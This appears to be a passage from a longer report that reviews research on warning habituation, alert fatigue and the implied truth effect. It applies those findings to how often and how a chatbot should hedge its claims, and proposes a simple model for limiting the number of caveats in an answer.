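Most experiments on hedged AI answers last a single session, in which participants see at most 50 answers. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could see thousands of hedges in a year. Even a well-placed hedge helps only while the reader still notices it and takes it seriously.

### Two reasons to ignore a warning

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps appearing. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory from 1970. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it, then automatically compare later warnings with that model. If a new warning looks similar, they pay less attention to it. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) stresses that this happens in the brain without any decision,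 so it isn't "willful carelessness".

People can also notice a warning and choose to ignore it because similar warnings are usually wrong. Someone whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast still hears it but reasonably assumes that nothing is on fire.

| | Habituation | Considered choice |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The person barely takes in the warning | The person notices the warning and expects a false alarm |
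| Main cause | Similar warnings appear often | Past warnings were often wrong |
| Effect of a break | Some attention returns | Probably little |
| Remedy | Show fewer warnings or change how they look | Make fewer mistakes |

A chatbot's users could have both problems, and fixing one may not help with the other. A more eye-catching caveat won't persuade a reader who has learned that the caveats mean little.

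People's own explanations don't always show whether they stopped noticing warnings or stopped believing them. In a laboratory study that Vance and colleagues cite, 81% of participants ignored a download warning. Of those, 56% said later that they did so because they saw warnings every day, which could mean either.

### Five days in a brain scanner

Brain imaging gives the most direct evidence of habituation. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, scanned 25 people as they looked at repeated security warnings, some of which kept changing their appearance. Responses in brain regions related to attention declined significantly less for the changing warnings than for those that always looked the same. The researchers then tested the four most effective changes (a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom) on 80 people using their own computers, with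 mouse movements as a stand-in for attention. The changing warnings again reduced habituation.

The imaging experiment lasted only one session, so it couldn't show whether attention recovers overnight or whether people also get used to warnings that change in appearance. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half appeared in four versions. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

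Attention dropped sharply after only the second viewing. People's eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Some attention returned overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. In the brain scans, the recovery was significant in nearly every area on the second, third and fourth days, but not on the fifth.

People habituated to the changing warnings too, but more slowly. Judging by the eye-tracking results, habituation was about a third slower within a day and about a fifth slower across the week. Changing a warning's appearance did not improve the overnight recovery.

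The conditions were artificial, since participants lay in a scanner and saw 260 images a day. They also had to rate how severe each warning was, so the experiment measured attention but not whether anyone would obey the warnings.

### Three weeks of app warnings

Vance and colleagues measured obedience in a second experiment, with 102 students using their own Android phones. On each of 15 weekdays, the students chose three apps from an online store, installed them and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app required. The researchers told the students to reject any app whose permissions included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording audio at any time or selling their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

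The students saw an average of about five warnings a day, just over a third of which listed a forbidden permission. One group always saw the same warning design, while the other saw a design that changed each time, drawn from 16 versions. The table shows how often students rejected the risky apps.

| Warning design | At the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

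In the study's statistical model, the odds of rejecting a risky app halved about every 26 warnings in the fixed group and about every 58 in the changing group. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds, although this estimate is imprecise.

The list of permissions varied from app to app in both groups, so the students with fixed warnings were missing new information in a familiar-looking box. Similarly, in an earlier experiment that the researchers reviewed, only 14% of people immediately noticed that a dialog box's text had changed after they had seen the box many times in quick succession.

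Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have decided that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. This doesn't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, because ignoring the warnings was equally harmless in both. But it could explain some or all of the 11-point fall in the group with changing warnings.

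### Reminders for doctors

Medical records software warns doctors about problems such as drug interactions and reminds them about recommended care such as vaccinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

Many overrides of clinical alerts are correct, so a high override rate doesn't show that doctors have stopped paying attention, though people often blame it on "alert fatigue". In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They recommend measuring it as a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known starting point.

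Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received more than 1.2 million reminders between 2010 and 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

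The researchers also checked whether clinicians became habituated to new reminders. If they had, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only one of the six new reminders, the one for flu shots, followed this pattern, and patients who came in late in the season had probably already had their shots elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues conclude that the problem was too many uninformative reminders combined with complex work.

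Six reminders are weak evidence against habituation, though, especially since these clinicians typically received over 4,000 reminders a year. They could have been habituated to the general format before the new ones arrived. In another study cited in the paper, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell steadily from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Removing uninformative alerts makes sense under either explanation, but the benefit may be modest. When one hospital dropped irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86%.

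### Warnings that people heed

Repeated warnings don't always fail. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during ordinary browsing. The table shows how often people clicked through to the site despite the warning.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
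| The site may be a scam to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

All of these warnings filled the page and made the user choose whether to continue. Warnings about harmful software and scams were almost never wrong, but identity warnings often were, because a legitimate site that is badly configured can trigger one. This gap in reliability probably explains much of the difference between the rows.

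Frequency may also have contributed. The most common identity problem in Chrome caused 56% of the identity warnings, and people clicked through 82% of those, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 18% of the warnings, and people clicked through 57% of those and took longer. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue, although people could also have learned that the most common problem was usually harmless.

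The browsers' click-through rates on identity warnings differ widely, partly because Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. Their click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although they behaved the same way in both.

These warnings were also rare. Chrome users who saw any warnings about harmful software saw an average of about three over five weeks, while a chatbot could easily put three hedges in one answer.

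### How hedges differ from warnings

A hedge doesn't interrupt the reader or require a decision. Browser signals that don't interrupt users have performed poorly in studies. Akhawe and Felt describe an eye-tracking study in which none of the 16 participants looked at the browser's security indicators, such as the lock icon, when browsing normally. In another study, 90% of people who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer fell for simulated scams, compared with 45% of those who saw a warning that interrupted them.

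Hedges have an advantage over a lock icon because they are part of the sentence the reader came for. Anyone who wants to know how long the eye drops keep has to read "The drops may keep for three months", although they could skim over "may". Hedges also vary in wording and apply to different claims, which should slow habituation. A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" that appears in the same place under every answer is much more like the fixed warnings the students learned to ignore.

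No published study appears to have tested whether an AI system's hedges lose their effect over days or weeks. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that users stop noticing standard disclaimers, or read them as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser extension that showed people warnings about risks as they used ChatGPT or Claude over several weeks. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of the warnings from other changes between weeks, and they call for longer trials to test whether people keep paying attention after the novelty wears off.

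People may become less cautious as they keep using an AI model. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people who talked to one for five days became more likely to say they would accept and act on its suggestions. The study wasn't about caveats, but growing trust in a model could make its caveats less effective even if readers still noticed every one.

The capital-city game described earlier is evidence against habituation, because players followed perfectly placed hedges more closely as the rounds went on. But chatbot users rarely get feedback that quickly, and many of the hedges they see will be on correct claims. Such false alarms therefore seem a bigger danger than habituation for hedges inside sentences, though habituation is probably the bigger danger for fixed disclaimers.

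### When unmarked claims gain credibility

Readers who do notice caveats may put too much trust in claims that lack them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false news headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines had a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the accuracy of the tagged headlines at 0.187 on average, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in a control group that saw no tags. They rated the untagged false headlines at 0.229, a small increase over the control group, about a third the size of the tags' intended effect. Of the participants asked about untagged headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

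A second study of 1,568 social media users found a larger effect. The researchers stamped "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked people which headlines they would consider sharing.

| Headline | No stamps on any headline | "FALSE" on most false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | | 16.1% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The stamps still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall because they covered so many of them. If the rates stayed the same at any level of coverage, stamping fewer than about 32% of false headlines would increase sharing. This threshold is rough, since people might infer less from a missing stamp if stamps were rare. But coverage is still a concern for a certainty check, because the check in the earlier worked example flagged only 17% of unjustified claims at its strictest setting.

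The second study found the same effect as the first using a different outcome measure, but the same team ran both. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists when participants are told how the labeling policy works, but doesn't retest it. In the second study, people knew that headlines without a stamp could be either true or unchecked, and the effect still appeared.

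Two of the chatbot experiments described earlier give mixed evidence of the same effect. Shading doubtful words seemed to make the unshaded ones more credible, but saying "I'm not sure" in some answers made people warier of unhedged answers too. This may be because readers treat "I'm not sure" as information about the whole system, but take shading on particular words to mean that someone has checked the rest.

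Claims that pass a good check should be more reliable, so some gain in credibility is desirable. The harm comes when errors that the check misses gain credibility too. Pennycook and colleagues found a remedy in their second study, where a further group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. This made it clear that headlines with no stamp had not been checked, and the group was slightly less willing to share them than the control group was.

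A chatbot could do something similar by naming the source of a claim it has verified, as in "The leaflet gives 28 days." Stamping every verified claim would be less wise. In the headline study, this put a stamp on 24 of the 32 headlines each person saw, and readers could start to ignore marks that appeared so often in every answer.

### Setting a limit

Adding a caveat can reduce the total number that readers act on. Suppose each additional caveat in an answer multiplies the chance that a reader heeds any one of them by *r*. Going from *n* caveats to *n* + 1 then increases the total only if:

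*r* > *n* / (*n* + 1)

Ancker and colleagues' study of reminders suggests an *r* of about 0.7. The table shows what that would mean for an answer, with the effect of a single caveat set to 1.

| Caveats in the answer | Chance of heeding each one | Total heeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.20 |

A third caveat would add very little, and a fourth would do harm. Nobody has measured *r* for a chatbot's hedges, and the figure for doctors is a correlation, so three isn't a recommended maximum. But if extra caveats weaken the others at all, adding more eventually does more harm than good.

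The check should therefore rank doubtful claims by how likely they are to be wrong and how much damage an error would do. A doubtful drug dose should come before a doubtful recovery date. *Safety Nudges* similarly recommends prioritizing consequential concerns and limiting repeated warnings within a conversation. Once the chatbot has told a user to check the leaflet for the eye drops, it has little reason to repeat this in its next answer unless the advice changes.

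Limiting the number of caveats creates a problem if the remaining doubtful claims appear without one, because readers may then trust those claims more. The check should correct those claims or remove them, since neither requires a caveat. If several claims are doubtful for the same reason, one sentence can cover them all, as long as it makes clear which claims it applies to.

Interruptions should be even rarer. A full-screen warning before a dangerous dose could work as well as the browser warnings about harmful software, but only if the check is almost always right when it triggers one.

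Changing the wording of caveats is riskier than changing their appearance. The app warnings that held students' attention changed in design, but the permissions kept the same meaning. If a chatbot alternates between "probably", "possibly" and "perhaps" for variety, readers may think its confidence has changed. It is safer to keep one word or number for each level of confidence and vary only the reasons given for doubt. For example, "I don't know when your cold started" and "The leaflet doesn't cover opened bottles" are worded differently because they describe different doubts.

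A developer can test whether users stop noticing caveats by recording how often they open a source after seeing one, starting when they first use the product. The records should separate caveats on wrong claims from caveats on correct ones, because ignoring a false alarm does no harm. If users open sources less often after caveats on wrong claims over several weeks, the developer can give a random group a new design or a few days without caveats. If that group then starts opening sources more often, that would suggest habituation. If it doesn't, users have probably learned that the caveats are often wrong, and the developer should make the check more accurate before redesigning its messages.
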